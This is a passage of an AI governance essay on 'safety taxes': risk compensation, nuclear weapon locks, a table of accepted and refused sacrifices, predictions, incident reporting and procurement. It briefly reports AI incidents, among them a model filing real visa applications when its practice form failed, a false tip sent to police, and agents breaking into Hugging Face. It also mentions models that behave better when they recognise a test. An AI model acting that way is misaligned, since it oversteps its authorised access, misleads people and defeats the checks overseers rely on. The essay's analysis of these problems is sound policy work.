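If rivals refuse a tax of 7, reducing it to 4 works in the two-rival example, because each would then pay even if the other didn't. But in the example, a developer can use better safety research only to make the same system safer. A real developer could also use it to build a more powerful system at the same level of risk.

Suppose a developer can release a careful version of its model, with a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost it 100, or a more powerful version that would earn it 5 more but has a 10% chance of the same disaster. The extra risk adds 8 to the developer's expected loss, so it chooses the careful version. Then researchers halve the powerful version's risk to 5%. The extra risk now adds only 3, so the developer switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 5%. If the researchers had cut the powerful version's risk to 1%, the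 developer would also have switched, but the chance of disaster would have fallen.

Economists call this risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains it using a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors. In the model, developers trade safety against performance, and a disaster harms others too. Competition makes the effect stronger because a developer can use the extra performance to beat its rivals. Small improvements in safety may then achieve little, but a large enough one still reduces the risk.

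The effect is weakest for developers who were already reckless. In the example, a developer that would earn 20 more from the powerful version chooses it from the start, so halving that version's risk from 10% to 5% brings a benefit with no downside. Modeling Cooperation describes such developers as operating at a "performance boundary", where more performance would be prohibitively expensive. Oddly, a modest safety breakthrough may therefore help most when developers don't care much about safety.

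Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that risk compensation can weaken or even reverse the benefit of better safety research when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies. Modeling Cooperation considers a complete reversal "highly unlikely" in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. They speed up instead, so the risk falls only to 66%. About a quarter of the benefit is lost, which is a much better result than the reversal in the example.

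Some of this may already have happened. Anthropic held Mythos back from the public until its safeguards were strong enough, then released Fable. Better safeguards therefore led to wider use of a more capable model. Customers benefited, so that isn't necessarily bad, but we can't count all the improvement in safeguards as a reduction in risk.

Helping the more careful developer is not a reliable solution either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the effect of a government subsidising one developer's computing. A huge subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. A small subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals can increase the risk, because the rivals may cut corners on safety to keep up.

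### Private reasons to pay for a shared benefit

In the two-rival example, a developer that pays a tax of 7 alone gets protection worth 4.75, which is 2.25 less than the tax. A real developer might make up the difference in several ways.

One is that an unreliable system usually harms its owner first. If failures of the developer's own system also had a 5% chance of causing it a private loss of 45, preventing them would be worth another 2.25, and the developer would pay. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers who ignore safety risk only their own gains. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the related point that safety is part of performance because nobody wants an unsafe agent. Its example is models that reason step by step in words, which improves their performance and makes them easier to oversee.

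This is convincing for everyday failures, because a company whose coding agent deletes its files has reason to fix the agent whatever its rivals do. It is less convincing for an agent that works well for years and causes harm only once it is powerful enough to escape control. Its owner has no earlier, smaller losses to learn from and shares the large loss with everyone else.

Careless developers can also lose money through customers and courts. Jensen and colleagues note that people are unlikely to buy self-driving cars unless they are both capable and safe, so the safety tax on such cars is small or nonexistent. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers who skip precautions lose all their income from the market if somebody finds out. If exposure would cost our developer sales worth 30, a 7.5% chance of exposure would be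 enough to make up the missing 2.25.

But customers can only punish what they can detect, and they care mostly about harm to themselves. A buyer may prefer a slightly better model even if it slightly raises the risk for the whole world. Liability could correct this for moderate accidents, but it works badly for a catastrophe because a court can't collect more than the company owns, and it may be unable to collect anything from a company protected by a foreign government.

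The contrast with sovereignty is also less sharp than the example suggests, because allies share some of its benefits. When Britain banned Huawei, its allies gained some protection for communications that passed through British networks. A state that cared about half as much about the other side's losses as its own would pay the tax of 7 alone, since 4.75 × 1.5 is about 7.1. Governments may well care that much about a close ally. The United States and China seem less likely to care that much about each other, and their cooperation matters most for a safety tax on the most advanced AI.

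### Locks on American nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice in the 1960s over whether to put coded locks on its nuclear weapons. These locks, known as permissive action links, stop a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. They help the owner keep control of its weapons and also protect its rivals, because an unauthorised launch could start a war that destroys both sides. The drawback is that a locked weapon might not work when it's needed.

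The idea gained support after members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases at the end of 1960. They found that American control over weapons assigned to allied forces was largely a formality, according to the transcript of a closed committee hearing (1962). Harold Agnew, a committee consultant, proposed an electronic lock with a master control held by Americans, in case of a seizure or a "Colonel's Revolt". President Kennedy halted deliveries of nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive.

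In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out five options in advice included in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). They ranged from locking a few missiles and aircraft bombs in allied hands to locking every weapon dispersed to NATO. Kennedy chose the broadest option, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The narrowest would have been ready in June 1963.

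The money was trivial for a superpower. The military objected mainly that the locks might reduce readiness. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that the locks were useful in some places, but that a hurried device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". He expected communications to be unreliable in a nuclear war. If an explosion destroyed a headquarters before it sent the codes, the weapons would be useless. The worry was realistic, because the committee had found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach its commander in Paris.

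Wiesner thought the locks themselves would not make the weapons less reliable. He thought commanders could solve the communications problem by giving the codes to the American officer guarding the weapons, which would restore the existing level of readiness. The government could therefore choose how much readiness to give up, and give up less in a crisis. But the risk of unauthorised use would also be higher in a crisis, so this flexibility would weaken the protection when it was most valuable.

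Even the committee that had promoted the locks didn't want them on every weapon. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, objected to putting them on weapons aboard American ships or wholly in American hands, because he thought they would cause needless delay. The locks for NATO weapons received the highest national priority in March 1963 (United States National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). That August the Pentagon postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman, the long-range missiles based in the United States, until it had a feasibility report (United States Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). The risk of unauthorised launch of the Navy's weapons became an issue only in the late 1970s, according to the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*.

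The locks are a counterexample to the claim that states never pay for protection that rivals share. Kennedy's order didn't depend on the Soviet Union doing the same. But he also had a strong private motive. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks, identifies control over allies as the original one. Adoption was slower where that motive was missing, as with Minuteman and the Navy, although the Soviet Union would have benefited from those locks too. We would expect this if Washington was paying mainly for its own control and its rival's safety was a by-product. Another explanation is that weapons held by American forces needed locks less, since they were less likely to fall into the wrong hands.

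Ordering the locks did not guarantee that they worked as intended. According to Bruce Blair's 2004 article, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later said that he had personally seen to it that Minuteman missiles had them and that he considered them essential. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, also reported, according to AMU Edge, that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set all the codes to eight zeros so that crews could launch faster. If Blair was right, McNamara thought he had tightened control over the missiles, while the commanders had avoided the loss of readiness that tighter control would have caused. The same could happen in an AI company whose directors order a safeguard but leave its settings to a team under pressure to beat a rival.

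## When costs were paid and what that predicts for alignment

We can learn more when the same decision-maker paid for control once and refused once than when one government paid and another refused, because two governments may want different things. Vodafone, for example, planned to remove Huawei equipment from the core of its European networks but would not rush to replace it in the access network.

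The cases so far contain seven pairs like this, and Britain added an eighth in December 2026. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced AI models. He warned that acting alone could restrict Britain's access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). In 2020 an earlier British government accepted a two-to-three-year delay to 5G to remove Huawei.

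### Costs accepted and costs refused

The table scores each decision on eight conditions:

- **Threat:** the decision-maker could say who or what might cause the harm.
- **Trigger:** a particular event had changed the danger or the options.
- **Substitute:** a safer or more controllable option could do nearly all the same work.
- **Others pay:** most of the cost fell on someone else, or a public fund repaid it.
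- **Narrow:** the measure covered only the most sensitive uses or systems.
- **Side benefits:** the measure brought sizeable gains besides control or safety.
- **Checkable:** an outsider could confirm compliance.
- **Rivals:** the decision-maker's main rivals faced the same cost.

Where a cell has two answers, the first is for the cost the decision-maker accepted and the second is for the cost it refused, narrowed or postponed. A single answer applies to both costs. The last three rows each describe one decision.

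| Decision | Threat | Trigger | Substitute | Others pay | Narrow | Side benefits | Checkable | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: no H200s for inference / for urgent training | yes | yes | yes / no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Britain: Huawei out of 5G / mandatory AI testing | yes / partly | yes | yes / no | yes | no / yes | yes / no | yes / partly | no |
| Vodafone: Huawei out of the core / quickly out of 4G access | yes | yes | yes | no | yes / no | yes | yes | no |
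| France: sovereign cloud for critical data / for a broad range of data | yes | no | partly | no | yes / no | yes | yes | no |
| India: local storage of payment data / of nearly all personal data | yes / partly | no | yes | yes | yes / no | yes | yes | no |
| US government: giving up Claude / giving up Mythos | yes | yes | yes / no | no | no | unclear | yes | no |
| White House: locks on NATO weapons / on Minuteman | yes / partly | yes / no | yes / unclear | no | yes / no | no | partly | no |
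| Anthropic: classifiers and a two-month delay / an open-ended pause | yes / no | no | yes / no | no | yes / no | yes / no | yes / partly | no |
| US Congress: replacing small carriers' equipment (paid) | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Moonshot: removing hacking data (paid) | yes | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| French health data platform: sovereign provider (refused) | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

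These scores are judgements, and another reader would change some of them. Schleswig-Holstein is missing because it expected to save money, and TikTok is missing because it was mostly paying to keep its users.

### Substitutes and scope made the difference

In nine of the ten cases where the decision-maker accepted a sacrifice, it had a usable substitute. In the tenth, France had one for some purposes. The decision-maker had no usable substitute in five of the nine cases where it refused. Scope also mattered, since six of the ten accepted sacrifices covered only the most sensitive uses or systems, compared with two of the nine refused. In all eight pairs, the sacrifice that the decision-maker refused either would have left it without a substitute or was broader than the one it accepted.

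Everyone who made the sacrifice could name the threat, but so could most of those who refused. Being able to name the threat may therefore be necessary, but it isn't enough.

Triggering events were about as common before payments (five of ten) as before refusals (four of nine). Shifting the cost to others was also about as common among payments (four of ten) as among refusals (three of nine). Britain and India each considered two measures that would have put most of the cost on companies, and each turned one down. Side benefits and checkable rules were somewhat more common among the payments, but most of the refused measures had them too.

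No decision-maker in the table had main rivals that faced the same sacrifice. States will evidently make sacrifices for their own protection even when their main rivals don't have to, and AI developers will make small ones. But the table has no cases where rivals had to make the same sacrifice, so it can't show how much more a developer would give up under that condition.

A measure requires less sacrifice when a substitute exists or its scope is narrow. The pattern is therefore close to the obvious point that people refuse large sacrifices, but it suggests that improving the safer system, or applying it to fewer uses at first, could make a precaution more acceptable without changing anyone's values.

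### Reasons to distrust the pattern

Eight pairs is a small sample, and the scores came after the outcomes were known, which makes it easy to call a substitute "usable" because somebody used it. A fairer test would have several people score the conditions from descriptions of new decisions that leave out the outcomes. If their scores for substitutes and scope didn't predict the outcomes better than chance, we should abandon the pattern.

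Famous cases of governments paying are also easier to find than quiet refusals. Suppose 100 governments consider an expensive measure and 20 adopt it. If journalists report 15 of the adoptions but only 4 of the refusals, a researcher will find that 15 out of 19 governments, or 79%, paid, when the true figure is 20%. Looking at pairs helps a little because it makes us search for refusals, but it leaves out every government that never paid for anything.

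Many of the cost estimates come from people who want to influence the decision. Deutsche Telekom helped pay for the higher estimate of the cost of removing Chinese equipment, and in November 2026 it urged the German government to resist the law (Seyfferth, 2026, *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act*). Supporters of a measure have an incentive to understate its cost. Either bias can make a refusal look like a response to cost when the real motive was something else, such as fear of China's reaction.

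Finally, the conditions tend to occur together. The pause that Anthropic stopped promising had no definite threat, no substitute and no limit on its scope, so we can't tell which of these mattered most. Britain's two decisions differ in even more ways, including the government that made them. Britain also gets some testing without a law. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October the Trump administration reversed its request that American developers not share unreleased models with the UK's AI Security Institute. Ministers may think a legal requirement would add little to what developers already do voluntarily.

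### A 1% running cost

The claims below about three hypothetical safety taxes are inferred from these cases, and no study has tested them. Each example assumes that the precaution does make a system better aligned.

Most leading developers would probably pay a safety tax of 1% of running costs on all their general products, even if no law required it. Anthropic's newest classifiers cost about that much. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models, the tax would be $100 million, half the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement that Anthropic put at risk to keep two limits on Claude. Customers would lose almost nothing, so a model with the classifiers is a nearly perfect substitute for one without them.

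The main doubt is whether developers will take alignment risks as seriously as weapons risks. Any director can picture the danger that a classifier guards against when it blocks questions about nerve agents, but a company may never have seen its own products show the deception that a monitor looks for. If the monitor also interrupts 5% of legitimate work, the true safety tax is well above 1%.

Open-weight models are a likely exception. Whoever downloads the model pays the running cost and can switch the precaution off. A hospital might leave it on, but a company that wants the cheapest answers has little reason to.

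This prediction would be wrong if two or more leading developers still weren't using such a precaution a year after outside testers had shown that it worked, cost 1% and rarely interrupted legitimate users. That would suggest that developers pay for protection against misuse but not for alignment.

### A three-month delay

A developer might delay its most capable model for three months if it could describe the danger and had an older model to sell in the meantime. It would probably give selected customers access first, as Anthropic did in a similar delay of about two months with Mythos. A developer is much less likely to delay every new model regardless of what competitors do.

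The size of the lead matters here. On December 3 the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed models. If American developers released nothing better for 91 days and Chinese developers kept up their pace, that gap would shrink to two days. This exaggerates the effect of a delay, because American developers have stronger unreleased models that they could keep improving in the meantime. Still, a three-month delay is difficult because it is nearly as long as the public lead. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the lead over authoritarian regimes limits how far democracies can slow down.

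On September 12, 2026, Amodei published a plan to slow the pace of AI development, and within hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it in general terms. Altman acknowledged that precautions such as monitoring "have significant costs" and said that pacing would be well worth them (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid for regulation that suited them.

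Sacks's challenge is a good test of willingness to pay a safety tax, even for people who don't share his suspicion. The endorsements required no sacrifice. OpenAI may have done more. Parekh (2026) mentioned in *AI*, a newsletter post about governments' slow response to AI incidents, that the company had paused training for a second time since July. The pauses are better evidence than any of the September statements if they delayed a model by months, but they are closer to ordinary maintenance if they lasted a few days while engineers fixed a fault.

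A binding promise from rivals to pay the safety tax too would most increase willingness to pay it. In the earlier two-rival example, each side refused to pay a tax of 7 alone but gained if both paid. A large lead over rivals or evidence that a particular model was dangerous would also help.

The prediction that developers won't repeat the delay alone would be wrong if a leading developer with a close rival held back several finished models in a row for three months each, without a government order or a promise from anyone else to do the same. Rivalry would not have been the main obstacle if a developer still refused to delay after every major competitor, including the Chinese ones, had accepted a delay that outsiders could check.

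### A permanent halving of performance

"Half the performance" could mean several things. If it means the aligned model does half as much work with the same computing power, the tax is 100% in Leike's terms. A company whose AI bill is 5% of its total costs would then pay 5% more overall, which is unpleasant but bearable for some uses.

If the halving applies to the length of tasks that a model can complete, more computing power may not help. Closed models doubled that length every 5.5 months by the estimate discussed earlier, so a permanent halving would mean staying 5.5 months behind. Users of the best American open-weight model accepted a slightly longer lag in December, but they did so for control, privacy or price, and they could switch at any time.

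Very few developers would accept either kind of halving for a general product while a rival sold the full version. Those most likely to accept it are operators of critical systems that would suffer first from a failure, such as a power grid, a nuclear command system or a hospital's drug-dosing software. They would accept it only for those systems and keep stronger models for office work. As Leike suggested, laboratories might also accept it for AI systems that do alignment research.

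The answer would change if a law stopped rivals from selling the stronger version, or if faster progress made half the best performance enough for most work.

The prediction for general products would be refuted if a leading developer sold only the weaker version for a year, even though it could legally have sold the full one and a rival was doing so. The prediction for critical uses would fail if grid operators and hospitals all chose the full version even for their most dangerous tasks, after credible tests had shown that the weaker one was much safer.

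### Incidents have changed reporting rules faster than anything else

The table gives little reason to think that triggering events bring about expensive measures. AI incidents in 2026 did produce some cheap ones quickly.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. A few days later it put Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day three federal agencies published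 voluntary practices for handling incidents.

The agencies' guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that undermine its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. This definition makes the threat from a misaligned system easier to name, which may matter more in the long run than the visa forms did.

But the practices are voluntary, and reporting an incident is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Britain had also seen several serious incidents by December but still rejected mandatory testing. On this evidence, an incident makes governments want information before it makes them accept weaker AI.

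Even the rules for reporting incidents have gaps. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance think tank. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends that reporting rules also cover near misses and incidents during training.

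A developer also has to notice that something went wrong before a government can respond. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company detected it only in late September.

### Can buyers check what they would be paying for?

A buyer that demands alignment needs a way to check that it was delivered. Buyers can already do this for narrow requirements. An agency can test how often a model refuses forbidden requests, require tamper-resistant logs of an agent's actions, and make the supplier report control incidents.

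General claims about alignment are much harder to check. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each independent test. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so if testers want this to be at most 5% when the model really does fail that often, they need about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

tests without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with that confidence, they need about 3,000 clean tests. For one in a million they need three million. And if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, no number of tests will be enough. The buyer would then need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use or research on what happens inside it.

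Outsiders often can't get that evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. It calls for auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information, and for standard assurance levels that show what a reader must assume to trust an audit's conclusions. A buyer could then ask for a low level of assurance for a translation tool and a high one for software that controls a dam.

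Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, including offices, badges and company laptops. Elham Tabassi of Brookings told Huamani and Chan that this arrangement remains voluntary and under the companies' control until they make their commitments firm and public. Tabassi also said that developers need scientifically valid ways to measure their models, and that regulation will have less force without them. Access would help auditors find problems, but nobody yet knows how to turn what they find into a reliable measure of alignment.

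Buyers can demand a good deal of safety, but not a guarantee of alignment. A badly written contract would get them mostly visible compliance.

### Procurement rules

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) points out that public bodies already govern their suppliers mainly through procurement. A government could therefore demand safer AI without passing a new AI law. The paper proposes turning principles such as human oversight into requirements that a buyer can verify. "A human must supervise the system" is much harder to enforce than "An operator must be able to stop the agent within ten seconds, and the supplier must demonstrate this every month."

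*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on the Global South, argues that governments can use each large purchase to demand independent evaluations, incident reports and clear liability. It predicts that such requirements will survive changes of government better than separate AI laws would. They also create work for local auditors, which might help to justify the cost.

One government may be too small a customer to change how a developer trains its models. If a precaution costs the developer 40 and a government's contracts bring in a profit of 15, the developer would rather lose the contracts. If three such governments insist on the same precaution, their contracts are worth 45 in profit, so the developer would take the precaution to keep them. This is the best reason for governments to agree on one standard. It also avoids the problem that worried Reynolds, since a developer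 would give up much more by leaving three markets than by leaving one.

Procurement can also work against safety limits, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. A rule that lets buyers set conditions helps alignment only if the buyers want alignment.

### Compensation, critical uses and shared standards

Compensation looks like a weak policy tool, since it doesn't seem to have made the telecom bans come any sooner. Paying developers for a delay would also reward whoever had built the most dangerous model, and money can replace three months of lost sales but not a lost lead over a rival. Governments would probably get more from funding work that many developers can reuse, such as better tests or safety techniques, although developers may use some of the improvement to move faster.

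**Starting with critical uses** fits the record better, and it puts the precaution where a failure would hurt the system's owner. Early buyers also help pay to develop the precaution, which may make it cheap enough for others later. To keep the scope from shrinking too far, a government could require a reason for each exception. China did this with Nvidia's H200 chips by making companies state how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Similarly, an agency that wanted a less safe model could be required to name the task the safer one had failed. But rules for critical uses would not cover a dangerous model used elsewhere.

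**Shared standards** would address that problem and the fear of losing to rivals. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models. His September essay ranked possible international agreements by how hard they would be to reach. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, followed by testing before release, a speed limit on self-improving AI systems, and a general slowdown or pause. The ranking is one executive's opinion, but it matches the table's order, with narrow measures first and open-ended ones last.

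The companies that would write the standards have a stake in what those standards require. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would decide how fast the technology should advance. Gomez competes with those labs, but a standard written by market leaders could easily require measures that only they can afford. It could also require only what they already do, which would cost them nothing and add no safety. Involving independent auditors and several governments would make both outcomes less likely, though each additional government would make agreement harder.
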